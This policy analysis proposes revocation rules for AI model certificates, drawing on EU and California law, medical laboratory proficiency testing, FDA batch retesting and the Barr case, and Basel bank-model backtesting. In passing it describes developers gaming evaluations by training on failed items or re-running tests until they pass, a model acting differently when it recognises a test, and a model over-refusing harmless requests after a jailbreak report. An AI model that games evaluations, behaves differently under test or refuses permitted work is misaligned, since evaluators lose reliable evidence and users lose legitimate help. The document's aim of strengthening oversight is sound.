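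CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, are drafting standards for the AI Act. In October 2025 they released a draft for public comment, prEN 18286, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its own compliance. They have also planned a framework for conformity assessment, where revocation rules would fit better. No published draft appears to set the number of failed evaluations or the minimum change in harm rate needed to withdraw a certificate, or a method for resolving disagreements.

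Leaving numbers out of a statute is sensible because legislators cannot revise them every time testing improves. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued similarly for SB 813 when the bill still provided for a commission, warning that detailed statutory requirements could be obsolete before they took effect. But unless a standard sets the numbers, each certifying body will choose its own.

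### How notice, reasons and appeal shape the evidence

The Fable 5 case showed that a developer can correct or dispute a fault only if it knows what the evaluators found. Evaluators therefore need to keep the exact requests and the records identifying the version they tested. A developer given these details can train the model on the failed requests and pass a re-test without fixing the underlying problem, so evaluators should hold back some similar requests for the re-test.

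A certifying body that must give reasons has to connect each result to a particular requirement. This is much easier if it sets the harm limit and the scoring rule before the test, including how to score cheating. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed depending on how cheating was treated.

For an appeal to work, people who did not make the original decision must be able to check the evidence. They need the full outputs and the scorer's labels, not just a summary such as "5% harmful", and ideally access to a stored copy of the model. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The EU Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation and notified bodies' decisions for ten years, but its minimum for a system's automatic logs is six months. A dispute in the third year of a four-year certificate could therefore depend on logs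 that the provider had lawfully deleted. When a certifying body opens an investigation, it should immediately require the provider to keep the relevant logs.

Some of this evidence will be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. SB 813's rule for IVOs' annual reports could also apply to test records. An IVO may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as is safe, and keep the full version for five years.

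Article 44 does not specify what happens to a certificate during an appeal, whereas California's proposed shutdown order would stay in force unless a court blocked it. A certifying body could keep a suspension in place during the appeal and postpone the final revocation. This would protect the public while still giving the developer a chance to prove the evaluators wrong.

Formal procedures can also make evaluators too cautious. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law. An evaluator worried about an appeal might run only standard benchmarks, which are easy to defend, and skip the improvised attacks that find new weaknesses. One solution is to let improvised attacks justify a suspension but require a repeatable test for revocation.

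### The objection about fragmented standards

TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 because other states were writing their own rules. It cited an Ohio proposal for IVOs and a Connecticut pilot programme, and warned that developers could face technically incompatible sets of "best practices". The committee's analysis lists two more possible sources of conflict. Illinois's legislature had passed a bill requiring annual outside audits of large frontier developers, and a draft federal bill would have created a national licence for IVOs. Under that draft, too, the regulator could suspend or revoke an evaluator's licence.

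The bill's supporters replied mainly that the existing situation was worse. The Alliance for Secure AI wrote that advanced AI had no consistent testing requirements and no reliable standards for who was qualified to test it. Newsom has argued that California's rules could become the baseline for national ones, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). This is a good argument for acting before Congress does, but it addresses TechNet's point about incompatible rules only if other states copy California.

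The enacted text requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet California's requirements. This would spare developers many duplicate audits. Two states could still reach opposite decisions about the same model, for example if one allowed a harm rate of 2% and the other 5%. Such a difference may be legitimate, since states can accept different risks. But they could agree on how evaluators record and report their tests, so that each state can apply its own limit to the same evidence.

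## Clinical laboratories and drug makers: repeated failures, re-tests and reinstatement

Unlike the Californian and EU laws, the American rules for medical laboratories set a threshold for failed tests. A laboratory that fails two of three consecutive tests on the same kind of work can lose its permission to do that work, and it has to pass two in a row to get it back. American drug regulators face the related problem of what a manufacturer may do when a batch of medicine fails a test and then passes a repeat.

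### How outsiders test a laboratory

Laboratories that test human samples such as blood and tissue for medical purposes need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces. For many common tests, they must also enrol in proficiency testing, in which an approved outside programme sends them samples without revealing their contents. Most sets arrive three times a year, according to the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory.

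*Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), sets the requirements for these programmes. Microbiology programmes must hold at least three testing events a year at roughly equal intervals, or two for tuberculosis and related bacteria, with at least five samples in each event. In bacteriology, at least a quarter of the samples must mix the important organism with harmless ones, and the contents must vary over time. A laboratory that correctly names the one organism in a sample but also reports one that isn't there scores only 50%, so it can't improve its score by listing everything it suspects.

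The programme also needs a reliable answer key. It compares each response with the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more reference laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. If neither group reaches 80% agreement, the programme can leave the sample ungraded. For tests that produce a number, the response must fall within a set distance of a target value. The Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) records that testing programmes tested possible limits on real proficiency-testing data before CMS proposed them.

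Laboratory staff know that the samples are a test, but not what they contain. They must therefore handle them like patients' samples, which includes testing them the same number of times, as the Wadsworth Center explains. A laboratory that normally runs a test once can't run it five times and report the most plausible answer. The analyst and the laboratory's director sign a statement that they followed this rule. The State of Oregon warns in an undated summary that a laboratory loses its certificate for a year if it sends a test sample to another laboratory before the reporting date.

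### From one failure to a sanction

The pass mark for most kinds of work is 80%, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. It is 100% for determining blood groups, detecting unexpected antibodies and checking whether donated blood is compatible with a patient, where one mistake could kill someone. A laboratory that skips a testing event or returns its results late usually scores zero, so it can't avoid a failure by not taking part.

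After one failed event, the laboratory must find and correct the problem, document what it did, and keep the record for two years, but its certificate is not yet at risk. If it fails two consecutive events, or two of three, its performance counts as "unsuccessful" under the regulation and CMS can impose sanctions. Both failures must be in the same subject, such as bacteriology, or in the measurement of the same substance. A laboratory that fails on potassium in January and on glucose in May has not failed repeatedly at either.

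eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* lists the main sanctions as suspending, limiting or revoking the certificate, or ending the laboratory's approval for payment by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. CMS can impose milder ones instead of these or in addition to them. A limitation is useful because it can stop a laboratory from doing one kind of test while it carries on with the rest. Larch could similarly lose its grade for tasks that involve deleting files and keep it for tasks that only involve reading code.

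A first case of unsuccessful performance often leads to training or technical help rather than a sanction. The laboratory must submit a plan of correction and then pass the next event, according to *Mandatory Citations*, a page from the laboratory accreditor ACHC. According to FindLaw's *Condition*, CMS can't choose training or technical help instead of a sanction if patients are in immediate jeopardy, if the laboratory has not shown that it is correcting the problem, or if it has a poor record.

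Immediate jeopardy means that a laboratory's failure to meet the rules has caused, is causing or is likely to cause serious harm. The regulations therefore treat severity separately from the number of failures. A body that certifies AI models could likewise suspend a model after one sufficiently dangerous result and count failures only for less urgent problems.

Counting failures is a slow way to detect poor work. If a laboratory's work deteriorates just after one testing event, about eight months will normally pass before it has failed the next two. It continues to report results to patients during that time, although inspections and its own quality checks may catch the problem sooner. The same schedule would work badly for AI models, since many would change or leave the market before the second test.

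The regulations don't specify how often competent laboratories fail, so the 80% pass mark alone is little help in estimating the risk of a false alarm. A laboratory passes a five-sample event if it gets at least four right. One that is right 95% of the time on each sample fails about 2% of events by chance, and one that is right 90% of the time fails about 8%. Waiting for a second failure makes false alarms much rarer, but a certifying body would need to know the error rate of its own test before adopting the rule.

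### Retesting the people who read smear tests

Smear tests for cervical cancer have a separate system. Every person who examines the slides must take a test each year, and the consequences grow with each failure:

| Test | Size | Pass mark | If the person fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual test | 10 slides | 90% | Retest within 45 days |
| Retest | 10 slides | 90% | Training, and someone else re-examines all of the person's later slides |
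| Further retest | 20 slides | 90% | Stop examining slides immediately |

Someone who has had to stop needs at least 35 hours of further education and must then pass another 20-slide test.

These rules protect competent people very well. If each slide counts equally, someone who classifies 95% of slides correctly has about a 9% chance of failing the annual test but only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of failing all three tests. However, someone who classifies only 80% correctly has a 61% chance of passing one of the two short tests, and only a 31% chance of failing all three and having to stop.

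The extra chances let some unqualified people pass, and the rules partly compensate by having someone else check the work of anyone who fails twice. A certifying body could do something similar with an AI model whose results are in doubt, for example by requiring a person to approve each risky action until a larger test is complete. Larch could then stay in use during the investigation with less risk to customers.

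### Getting permission back

To be reinstated, a laboratory that has lost its certification for a kind of test must show "sustained satisfactory performance" on two consecutive proficiency testing events. One may take place on site, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*. The suspension or limitation must also last at least six months, according to FindLaw's *Condition*. MLO's *Dear API Abby*, an advice column in a trade magazine, tells laboratories to find the root cause of their failures before attempting the two events. The regulator then reviews both the correction and the scores.

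That review matters because two small tests are weak proof of a recovery. These are the chances that a laboratory passes when each event has five samples:

| Share of samples it gets right | Passes one event | Passes two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 84% |
| 70% | 53% | 28% |
| 50% | 19% | 4% |

A laboratory that is wrong three times in ten has better than a one in four chance of passing both events without improving. If it could enter as many pairs of events as it liked, it would eventually pass. The six-month minimum slows repeated attempts, and the requirement to correct the cause gives the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on luck.

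AI evaluators can run thousands of attempts in the time a laboratory needs for five samples, so they don't need to accept such weak evidence. A reinstatement test for a model should be larger than the test that led to the loss of its level, because evaluators now have reason to suspect a fault. A fixed six-month wait makes less sense for a model. If the developer replaces a faulty filter in a week and large tests on two dates confirm the repair, a longer ban adds little evidence, though it may still deter carelessness.

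### Checking the inspectors

Private organisations inspect many of these laboratories on the government's behalf. Under the regulations, CMS or a state agency re-inspects a sample of them to measure how often the private inspectors miss serious deficiencies. In the regulations' example, government inspectors re-inspect 200 laboratories and find serious deficiencies in 60. The private organisation had found comparable deficiencies in 22 of those, and the other 38 were probably already deficient when its inspectors visited. The "rate of disparity" is therefore 38 out of 200, or 19%.

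That figure makes the organisation look better than it is, because it missed 38 of the 60 deficient laboratories (63%). A body supervising AI evaluators should report both percentages. It could retest some of the models each evaluator had passed, which would reveal evaluators that were too lenient to please their clients. But there are few frontier models, so it might take years to collect enough cases to compare evaluators fairly.

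### When a batch of medicine fails

A drug maker tests each batch of medicine before release. For instance, tablets may have to contain 90% to 110% of the labeled amount of active ingredient. A result outside the limits is called out of specification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what should happen next in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets binding manufacturing rules.

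The laboratory first checks whether it made a mistake. The analyst keeps the prepared samples, and a supervisor reviews the method, raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals. They can test a suspected cause directly. For example, if they think an instrument briefly malfunctioned, they can run the same solution through it again.

If a drug maker finds clear evidence of a testing error, it discards the result and uses a re-test in its place, but keeps the original data and records the reason. The FDA expects such errors to be rare and regards frequent ones as a sign of poor training, equipment or care. If the drug maker can't identify an error, the original result stands, even if every later test passes.

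The company must then widen the investigation to include production, and often runs more tests. A re-test uses the original sample and is preferably done by a different analyst with at least as much experience. The company may take a new sample from the batch only in some circumstances, such as when evidence shows that the original did not represent the batch. Otherwise, it could keep drawing samples until one passed.

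The company must fix the maximum number of re-tests in advance and may not change it after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory when it reaches that limit, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. The limit applies only to tests that could lead to the batch's release, so the company may keep testing a rejected batch to find out what went wrong.

A drug maker may not use an average to hide a failing result. The FDA gives the example of a batch that scores 89% at first and then 90% and 91% on re-tests. The average of 90% is within the limits, but the re-tests suggest that the original result was about right. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest that the test or product varies too much to trust. The company should therefore judge each result separately. It may report an average as a single result only if the test method specified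 this beforehand, including how many measurements to take and how far apart they may be.

A company can still release a batch after an unexplained failure. In another of the FDA's examples, a batch scores 89.5% and then passes seven re-tests with scores between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, production is normal, the manufacturing process has a good record and other tests agree with the re-tests. The company might then reasonably conclude that the original result was wrong. The seven passes would not be enough without the other evidence, and the FDA tells companies to err on the side of caution.

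If the investigation confirms a failure, the company also has to check other batches and products that might share the cause. This would have been relevant to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. When an evaluator confirms a fault in one product, a certifying body should ask which others could have it.

### Why unlimited re-testing defeats a test

If a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tests (1 − 0.8⁵), 89% in ten and 99% in twenty. A company that retests until a batch passes and ignores the earlier failures can therefore release almost any batch. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and reports that its inspectors have caught companies doing it.

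The same thing could happen with an AI model. If Larch's true harm rate has risen to 5%, it has a 21% chance of passing a 200-attempt test that fails models with eight or more harmful outcomes. A developer that ran the test five times and submitted the best result would have a 69% chance of passing without falsifying anything. The evaluator's report on the successful run could also be accurate.

The extra tests are useful, and the problem comes from discarding the failures. In the 1,000 attempts across all five runs, Larch would produce about 50 harmful outcomes if its rate were 5% and about 20 if it were the permitted 2%. A rule that failed models with 33 or more harmful outcomes in total would be wrong less than 1% of the time at either rate. Developers should therefore register each test before it begins and report every result, including those from evaluators whose contracts they ended.

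### The Barr Laboratories decision

The legal limits on re-testing in American drug manufacturing come largely from a dispute between the FDA and Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic medicines. FDA inspectors had criticised Barr's handling of failed tests in 1989, 1991 and 1992. The government sued in June 1992, and Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled on 4 February 1993 in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*.

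Barr had a two-of-three rule for releasing batches. If a chemical test failed and the laboratory could not find a mistake, two more analysts tested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both re-tests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. One expert pointed out that Barr would therefore release a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% when the minimum was 90%. The differences were within the precision of the test, so the two passes were no more believable than the failure.

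The judge rejected Barr's rule and held that re-testing "cannot continue ad infinitum". A company needs to set in advance the point at which it will stop testing and make a decision. But he also rejected the government's position that one unexplained failure should condemn a batch. He called this extreme because it would apply even if one tablet in a million failed.

He declined to replace either rule with another number, because the right amount of testing depends on the product's history, the type of test and the batch's other results. In a footnote citing an FDA inspector's testimony, he suggested that passing three of four tests, or five of six, could not overcome a failure, but that passing seven of eight possibly could. The FDA later gave an example with the same ratio, one failure and seven passes.

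The footnote doesn't explain what error rates seven of eight would produce. If re-tests are independent, the chance of a batch passing after an initial failure depends on the rule as follows:

| Chance of passing any one test | Any one of five re-tests | Both of two | All seven of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 97% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 80% | over 99% | 64% | 21% |
| 95% | over 99% | 90% | 70% |
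| 99% | over 99% | 98% | 93% |

Barr's rule corresponds to the column for two re-tests, although its limit on the average would have stopped some batches. Requiring seven passes would keep many more bad batches off the market, but it would also block 30% of batches that pass any single test 95% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how precise the test is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. BioPharm International later criticised the ruling's statistics and argued that the judge's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response had turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. Even so, it agreed that accepting a batch because of one pass after repeated failures was the field's most significant abuse of statistics.

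### Failures that later passes cannot cancel

Judge Wolin accepted Barr's practice of repeating and averaging tests that use living microorganisms, because their results vary naturally. Barr had to keep the original failures in the average or have a valid statistical reason to exclude them. He treated chemical tests differently because a chemical test of a well-mixed sample should give nearly the same answer every time, so conflicting results mean something has gone wrong.

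Content uniformity tests check whether individual tablets contain similar amounts of a drug. A pass and a failure can both be correct, because one tablet may be good and the next bad. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8% of the stated amount of codeine, below the outer limit of 75%. Barr tested fifty more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. The judge ordered a recall because Barr had no reason to think the original ten were unrepresentative and because the product had a history of uneven tablets.

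Both kinds of variation occur in AI tests. A model's average score on a programming benchmark varies from run to run, and evaluators can reasonably average several runs if they set the number beforehand. But when they test for rare harm, a model can produce a working cyberattack on one request and refuse the next fifty. The refusals help evaluators estimate how often the harm occurs, but they don't invalidate the attack. Evaluators should discard that result only if they find an error, such as a scorer that mistook a refusal for an attack.

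The judge ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches the government had challenged. He did not order recalls of the other three, including one with several failed results that Barr had investigated thoroughly and explained. He also declined to shut the company down. Barr had to stop distributing 24 products until it proved its manufacturing processes were reliable, but it could keep selling 15 others if it tested them properly.

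Barr later accepted extra monitoring for the products it brought back. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, a consent order required it to report failed results for two years after the FDA approved the evidence for each product's manufacturing process, except when the failure was a clearly documented laboratory error. *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, also in Pink Sheet, reported that the FDA added relevant parts of the ruling to its guide for inspecting drug laboratories. A reinstated AI model could have a similar period of closer reporting, which would catch repairs that worked in the test but not in use.

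### What carries over to AI models

The drug rules offer a good sequence for an evaluator to follow when a model fails a test. The evaluator should first save the outputs and settings and look for an error in the scorer, harness or test items. If it finds one, it can correct the error and repeat the test. Otherwise the failure stays on record, and the evaluator runs the number of re-tests that the certificate specified.

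The rules also show that an unexplained failure can count as evidence without being conclusive. Judge Wolin's refusal to set one number of re-tests for all products is reasonable because medicines vary so much, and AI models vary too. But his approach relied on scientific judgement, which a company under commercial pressure could interpret in its own favour. For AI, it is better for the certifying body to choose a number for each certificate before testing, using data on how much the test's results vary, and to state that number in the certificate.

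Proficiency-testing programmes depend on samples that the laboratories haven't seen. Public AI test items leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, and private ones stop being secret once the developer receives the evidence against its model. An AI evaluator therefore needs a steady supply of new items, as those programmes do.

An answer key is also harder to establish for AI outputs. Leaving out samples on which fewer than 80% of experts agree works well in tests of identifying bacteria, but disagreement about AI outputs can be greatest where there is real harm, as it was among Wan and colleagues' automated scorers. Leaving out every disputed output could remove most of the evidence of danger, so evaluators should send those outputs to qualified people instead.

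A laboratory's certificate belongs to an organisation that outlasts changes in staff and equipment, so it makes sense to add up failures over a year. A model's certificate covers only one version. If Larch 2.1 fails in January and Larch 2.3 fails in May, neither version has failed twice. A certifying body can avoid this problem by running all three tests on the same version within a few weeks. It could also keep a separate record for the developer, because repeated failures across versions suggest that the developer's own testing is poor.

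Laboratory staff can promise to treat a test sample like any other, and inspectors can check their records and punish them for lying. But a developer's signed statement can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the developer may not know. The model could pass every re-test and still be dangerous in use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by making test requests resemble real work and comparing the results with records of how the model behaves for customers. If the two differ, further passes on the same test should not restore the model's certification level.

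## Bank risk models: thresholds set from published error rates

Two failures in three tests trigger action under the laboratory rules, but the rules don't include how often a competent laboratory would fail by chance. Banking supervisors published that kind of figure in 1996, when they set limits for banks' risk models. These models estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading, and supervisors use the estimates to set the capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold.

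A bank needs less capital if its model makes its trading look safer, so supervisors have to check the model. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a method for comparing the model's past forecasts with the bank's actual results. The Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors from major economies, and its standards take effect when countries write them into their own rules.

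### Three zones

Each day, the model forecasts a loss, called value-at-risk, that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the forecast is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, the day counts as an exception. Every quarter, supervisors count the exceptions in the latest twelve months. That period has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

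Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was roughly its value-at-risk times a multiplier, which rose with the number of exceptions:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | Usually none |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75 or 3.85 | A higher multiplier unless the bank can justify an exemption |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | An automatic increase, and the bank must start improving the model at once |

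A bank with ten exceptions therefore needed a third more capital than a bank with the same forecast and four exceptions. In the most serious cases, the supervisor could forbid the bank to use its model to calculate required capital.

### How the Committee chose five and ten

If each day is independent and losses exceed the forecast with probability p, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is:

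probability = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 1%, and the formula gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions and a 6.7% chance of exactly five. The probabilities for five or more add up to 10.8%, which is the chance that an accurate model leaves the green zone.

The Committee repeated the calculation for models that understate risk, whose forecasts fail on 2% to 5% of days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a later document, reprints the results. These are the two kinds of error for three possible cut-offs:

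| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | Missed if forecasts fail on 2% of days | 3% of days | 4% of days | 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | about 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution and a model fails on 3% of days rather than 1%, its loss forecasts are about a fifth too low, and the bank's capital will be too low by the same proportion.

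The Committee rejected a single pass mark because no cut-off gives acceptable rates for both errors. A cut-off of five exceptions would reject about one in nine accurate models each year, while a cut-off of ten would miss most models that fail three times as often as they should.

The Committee's method for setting the boundaries is easy to misread. The yellow zone starts at five exceptions, the lowest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The false-alarm rate is 10.8% rather than 5%, because a model with exactly five exceptions is already in the yellow zone. The Committee explains this in a note, but a certifying body would do better to print the false-alarm rate next to the threshold.

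### What happens in the middle zone

Under the 1996 framework, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier for a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank shows that its model is fundamentally sound. The increase is meant to correct the forecast's likely error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast fails on 2% of days. Under a normal distribution, it would have to be 1.14 times as large to fail on only 1%. Multiplying the base multiplier of 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4, the multiplier for five exceptions.

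The bank has to document and explain every exception. The Committee groups the possible explanations by how much they count against the model:

- **Basic errors.** The bank may have recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly or made a mistake in a calculation. The penalty should apply, and the supervisor may need to stop the bank using the model.
- **Lack of precision.** The model may treat some investments too crudely. All models do this to some extent, but the penalty should apply if this bank's model does it more than others.
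- **Bad luck or unusual markets.** An accurate model will still fail on 1% of days, and markets sometimes become more volatile than past data suggested. The supervisor may decide not to impose a penalty.
- **Later trading.** The bank may have changed its positions after the model made its forecast. This doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, but the supervisor should still consider a penalty.

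A bank can also run the test separately for each part of its trading business to find the source of the problem. Supervisors should worry more about losses far beyond the forecast than about those just over it.

This approach treats an accurate model much less harshly than a single pass mark at five would. A bank whose accurate model reaches five by chance keeps the model and faces a capital requirement about 13% higher, which it can contest. A model that fails on 3% of days has about a 13% chance of being in the green zone, 65% in the yellow and 22% in the red, so its bank will probably have to answer questions, though outright rejection is unlikely.

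Under the zone system, supervisors make better decisions because the enquiry brings in new evidence, and their mistakes do less harm because the first penalty is small. The zones add no information to the 250 days of data. A model that fails on 2% of days still has a 44% chance of avoiding any enquiry in a given year.

An automatic penalty is easier to justify in the red zone than in the yellow. Over ten separate years, an accurate model has about a 68% chance of entering the yellow zone or worse at least once, but only about a 0.3% chance of reaching the red. The Committee allowed one narrow departure from the automatic penalty, for a sudden and lasting change in financial markets. Such a change could cause all ten exceptions by itself, and the supervisor might then only require the bank to update its model quickly.

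### Too little data, and losses that come together

The Committee acknowledged in 1996 that a test like this can't catch every bad model without raising false alarms about many good ones. Using 500 days of data would help only partly. The same method would start the yellow zone at nine exceptions, giving an accurate model a 7% chance of leaving the green zone and a model that fails on 3% of days a 4% chance of staying in it. But a model that fails on 2% of days would still stay in the green zone a third of the time, and the supervisor would be relying partly on trades from two years earlier. The Committee defended the one-year test by arguing that clear but imperfect limits are better than judgement alone.

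A more serious problem is that exceptions tend to cluster, which breaks the assumption that days are independent. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) covers six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Exceptions occurred on fewer than 0.5% of days on average, but almost all fell between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. At two of the banks, the average loss on those days was about twice the forecast.

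The 2007–2009 financial crisis produced the same pattern on a larger scale. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, examined five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, but their models were far too cautious for years before the crisis and then failed repeatedly during it. The models adjusted slowly because they relied on market data going back an average of about three years. A correct long-run average can therefore hide repeated failures in a crisis, when the model is most needed.

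Both studies found that a simpler statistical model, based only on a bank's past profits and losses, adapted faster. It still had too many exceptions during the crisis, so better modelling would have reduced the problem but not removed it. The critics' evidence weakens the claim that red-zone false alarms are extremely rare, because one market shock can cause many exceptions. An AI model's harmful outputs can also share one cause, which may happen when many test prompts come from the same template.

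### Banks that look too safe

Some banks had far too few exceptions. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found only 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks, when accurate models would have produced about 74. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001), a discussant from the European Central Bank suggested that one reason for excessive caution is that supervisors penalize banks for too many exceptions but not for too few.

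Over-reporting risk also costs a bank money, because a higher forecast raises its capital requirement. CFA Institute (2018), summarising research by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, describes a trade-off between saving capital by under-reporting risk and avoiding punishment for exceptions. Banks can therefore have an incentive to report too much risk or too little. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* reports that 15 large global banks averaged 0.62 exceptions a quarter between 2002 and 2012. Accurate models would produce almost exactly that number, but the average could combine cautious reports in quiet years with understated risk in bad ones.

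Part of the apparent caution came from faulty test data. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks checked their models against profits that included fees and commissions, which the forecasts left out. Suppose a bank with a €10 million loss forecast loses €11 million on its investments and earns €2 million in fees. Its recorded loss is €9 million, so the test misses the exception. O'Brien and Szerszen note that Basel rules effective in 2013 required banks to exclude such income from the test.

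If a safety test counts only harmful outputs, AI developers could pass it by making their models refuse more harmless requests, as Fable 5 did after its return. A certifying body should therefore measure unnecessary refusals too.

### The rule in force now

The 1996 document is no longer in force, but the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* keeps the same boundaries of five and ten exceptions, although it calls the middle zone amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.50 to 2.00, which keeps the maximum increase at one third. Supervisors apply it to a different measure of risk, the average loss on the worst days, but still use value-at-risk to count exceptions.

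Banks now have to test their models against both their actual results and the results they would have had if they hadn't traded that day. Supervisors use the higher of the two exception counts. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving data out.

Each trading desk, a group of traders with its own portfolio, also has to pass tests. A desk loses permission to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, and a second limit covers less extreme losses. The first limit is lenient. According to the Committee's tables, a desk whose forecasts fail on 5% of days would stay within it about 52% of the time. But an accurate desk would almost never exceed it, which partly justifies the leniency, because a desk that exceeds the limit loses the model.

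Desks must also show that the risk model's daily profits and losses match those from the bank's pricing systems. A desk loses permission to use its model if the correlation between the two falls below 0.70. To regain permission, it must have a correlation above 0.80, pass a second comparison, and have stayed within the exception limits for the past 12 months. The gap between 0.70 and 0.80 prevents a borderline desk from losing and regaining permission with every small fluctuation. A desk without permission calculates its capital with a standard formula, so supervisors can withdraw the model without closing the desk.

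Countries have been slow to adopt the newer Basel rules. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* reported in June 2026 that the European Commission had postponed full application from January 2027 to the end of 2029, unless member governments or the European Parliament objected. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes the same decision as temporary adjustments that would apply from January 2027. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that the EU's permanent version was still under discussion.

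American regulators proposed their version on 19 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, but Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) found in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that it had no implementation deadline. The regulators do not appear to have issued a final rule. Until new rules take effect, supervisors in both places rely on older rules that use the 1996 zones and multipliers.

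### What an AI certificate should publish

A certifying body can defend a threshold only if it publishes both of the threshold's error rates. People may disagree about whether an 11% false-alarm rate or a 44% chance of missing a bad model is acceptable, but they can see the choice the Committee made. If a certifying body says only that it will revoke a certificate after "three failed evaluations", people can't judge whether three is strict or lenient.

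Those rates are meaningful only if the certificate also states the number of attempts, the harm rate at which a model still qualifies for its level, and the higher harm rate that the test should detect. It needs to give several values for the higher rate, as the Committee's table does, because a rule that catches severe degradation may miss moderate degradation most of the time. The certificate should also state its assumptions. The Committee published both the expected rate of exceptions and its assumption that days are independent, which allowed researchers to show that exceptions cluster and that some banks had far too few.

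AI evaluators will find the error rates harder to calculate, because a binomial table leaves out mistakes by the scorer. They can estimate the full rates by running the whole procedure on reference models, as in red-team tests, and should publish those rates with the threshold.

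## Five revocation rules applied to one model

Bank supervisors can look up how often ten exceptions would condemn an accurate model. None of the other cases offers such a figure, and they differ on nearly every other part of a revocation rule too:

| Case | Trigger | Failed tests needed | Who tests | Re-test rule | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A reported jailbreak | One report | An outside company | None published | New classifier, then government approval |
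| EU certificate (Article 44) | Requirements no longer met | Not specified | Notified body | None stated | Correction by a deadline avoids withdrawal |
| Medical laboratory | Score below the pass mark | Two in a row, or two of three | Outside programme | Fixed schedule, usually three a year | Corrected cause and two passes in a row |
| Batch of medicine | Result outside the limits | One, unless a testing error explains it | Manufacturer | Maximum fixed in advance | Release only if a wider investigation supports it |
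| Bank risk model | Losses beyond the forecast | Five start an enquiry, ten bring an automatic penalty | Bank, under supervision | Latest 250 trading days | For a trading desk, stricter tests and a year within the limits |

The best way to compare the reasoning behind these rules is to apply it to one set of test results.

### The invented model and the five rules

Alder is an invented model whose certificate allows a harm rate of up to 1%. Its harm rate is exactly 1% when it is sound and 3% when it is degraded. Each evaluation uses 500 prompts, and Alder fails if 10 or more outputs are harmful. If the prompts are independent, a sound Alder fails an evaluation 3.1% of the time and a degraded Alder fails 93.3% of the time.

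The certifying body could use any of these rules:

- One failure: revoke after a single failed evaluation.
- Two-of-three: revoke if two of three evaluations fail.
- Pooled test: run 1,500 prompts as one test and revoke at 30 or more harmful outputs, which is the same 2% pass mark.
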